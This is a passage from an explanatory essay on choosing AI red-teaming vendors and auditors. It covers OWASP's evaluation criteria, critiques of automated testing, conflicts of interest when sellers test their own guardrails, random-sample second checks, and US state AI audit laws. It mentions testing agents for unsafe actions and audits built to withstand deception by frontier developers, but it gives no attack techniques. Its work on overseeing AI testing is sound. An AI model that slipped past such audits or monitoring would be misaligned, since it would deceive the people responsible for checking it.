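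According to Help Net Security, the guide's warning signs include stock attacks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that cover an agent's words but not its actions. For agents, the suggested criteria include how often the system makes an unsafe call to another program. The bank whose chatbot could issue refunds would count the payments the chatbot ordered as well as those it promised. Buyers should also expect logs that let them replay a multi-step attack, and a clear answer about whether outside model providers receive their data.

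These criteria mostly concern the quality of the evidence. They would help the retailer catch an invented flaw or an unexplained severity score, whatever the seller's motives. But Help Net Security's summary includes no questions about what else the seller sells, who owns it, or whether it will test its own fix. A buyer should ask those too, because a seller could report only reproducible flaws and still leave out the ones in its own guardrail.

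The German security consultancy usd welcomed the guide but found it too focused on automated tools. The consultancy's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) argues that tools do useful groundwork but can't replace creative testing by people who understand the system. It also objects to the guide's division between simple and advanced systems, because even a supposedly simple chatbot, such as the bank's, may handle sensitive data or trigger actions.

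The consultancy usd sells testing by human experts, and its article ends by inviting readers to get in touch, so its criticism of automated tools also advertises its own work. The criticism may still be right, and Microsoft's red team and CSET have also stressed the limits of fixed tests. A buyer could accept the point about human judgement without having to hire usd.

### Whether strict separation costs too much

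One objection to strict independence is that it would exclude many of the people who know most about attacks. Companies that protect live systems see new attacks every day, and few specialist vendors sell only testing. If the retailer insisted on a tester with no guardrail product, no consulting business and no link to a model developer, it might have to settle for a less capable tester or find none.

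A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, argues that the methods and qualified auditors needed for the Illinois audits don't yet exist, Tech Jacks Solutions reports. Both groups represent businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the shortage they describe is real. The disagreements between judges show that the field is far from having a common way to measure even a single attack. A registry can list who is allowed to sell audits without showing which auditors are good.

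Still, this is a better argument for developing standards than for letting sellers grade their own fixes. Standard setters can draw on guardrail companies' knowledge without letting those companies certify their own products. Companies can also contribute attacks to a shared collection that other testers use. And in Gujarat, some of the same audit firms reported more honestly once the terms of their work changed, so independence doesn't always require new experts.

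Access is easier to provide than expertise. SB 315 entitles the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. An outsider can therefore see confidential material without becoming a partner or supplier. A contract could give the retailer's tester access to the system prompt and payment software on similar terms.

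Disclosure is the cheapest of the lighter measures. A report could state what else the seller offers, whether it expects to sell the client a fix, and who supplied the guardrail, the target model and the judge. The news stories about SPLX's test of GPT-5 didn't mention that SPLX sold protection, so disclosure would have helped their readers. But disclosure doesn't change the seller's incentives, and it helps only if the buyer responds, for example by asking for the full log or getting a second opinion.

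A second tester changes more, because the seller knows that someone may catch its mistakes. The second tester can check a random sample of replies instead of repeating the whole scan. If the seller has wrongly recorded one reply in 20, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If only one reply in 200 is wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 600. The client should choose and pay the second tester directly, since a firm that depends on the seller for referrals has a reason to agree with the seller's results.

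Rules could also match the strength of the check to the stakes. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. SB 813 as enacted omits the two grades in an earlier version, which a California State Assembly analysis described as a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced grade for systems that went well beyond it.

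According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one early version of the bill would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law dropped that presumption, so an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case. This limit is sensible while audits vary so much, because the presumption would have given developers another reason to look for a lenient auditor.

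Grades could help the retailer's board ask for a quick scan of a chatbot that only answers questions and a deeper independent test of one that moves money. But a single grade can hide a conflict of interest. A long audit with full access by the company that sold the guardrail has different weaknesses from a one-day scan by a company with nothing else to sell. The label would need to show separately how deep the test went and what the tester stood to gain.
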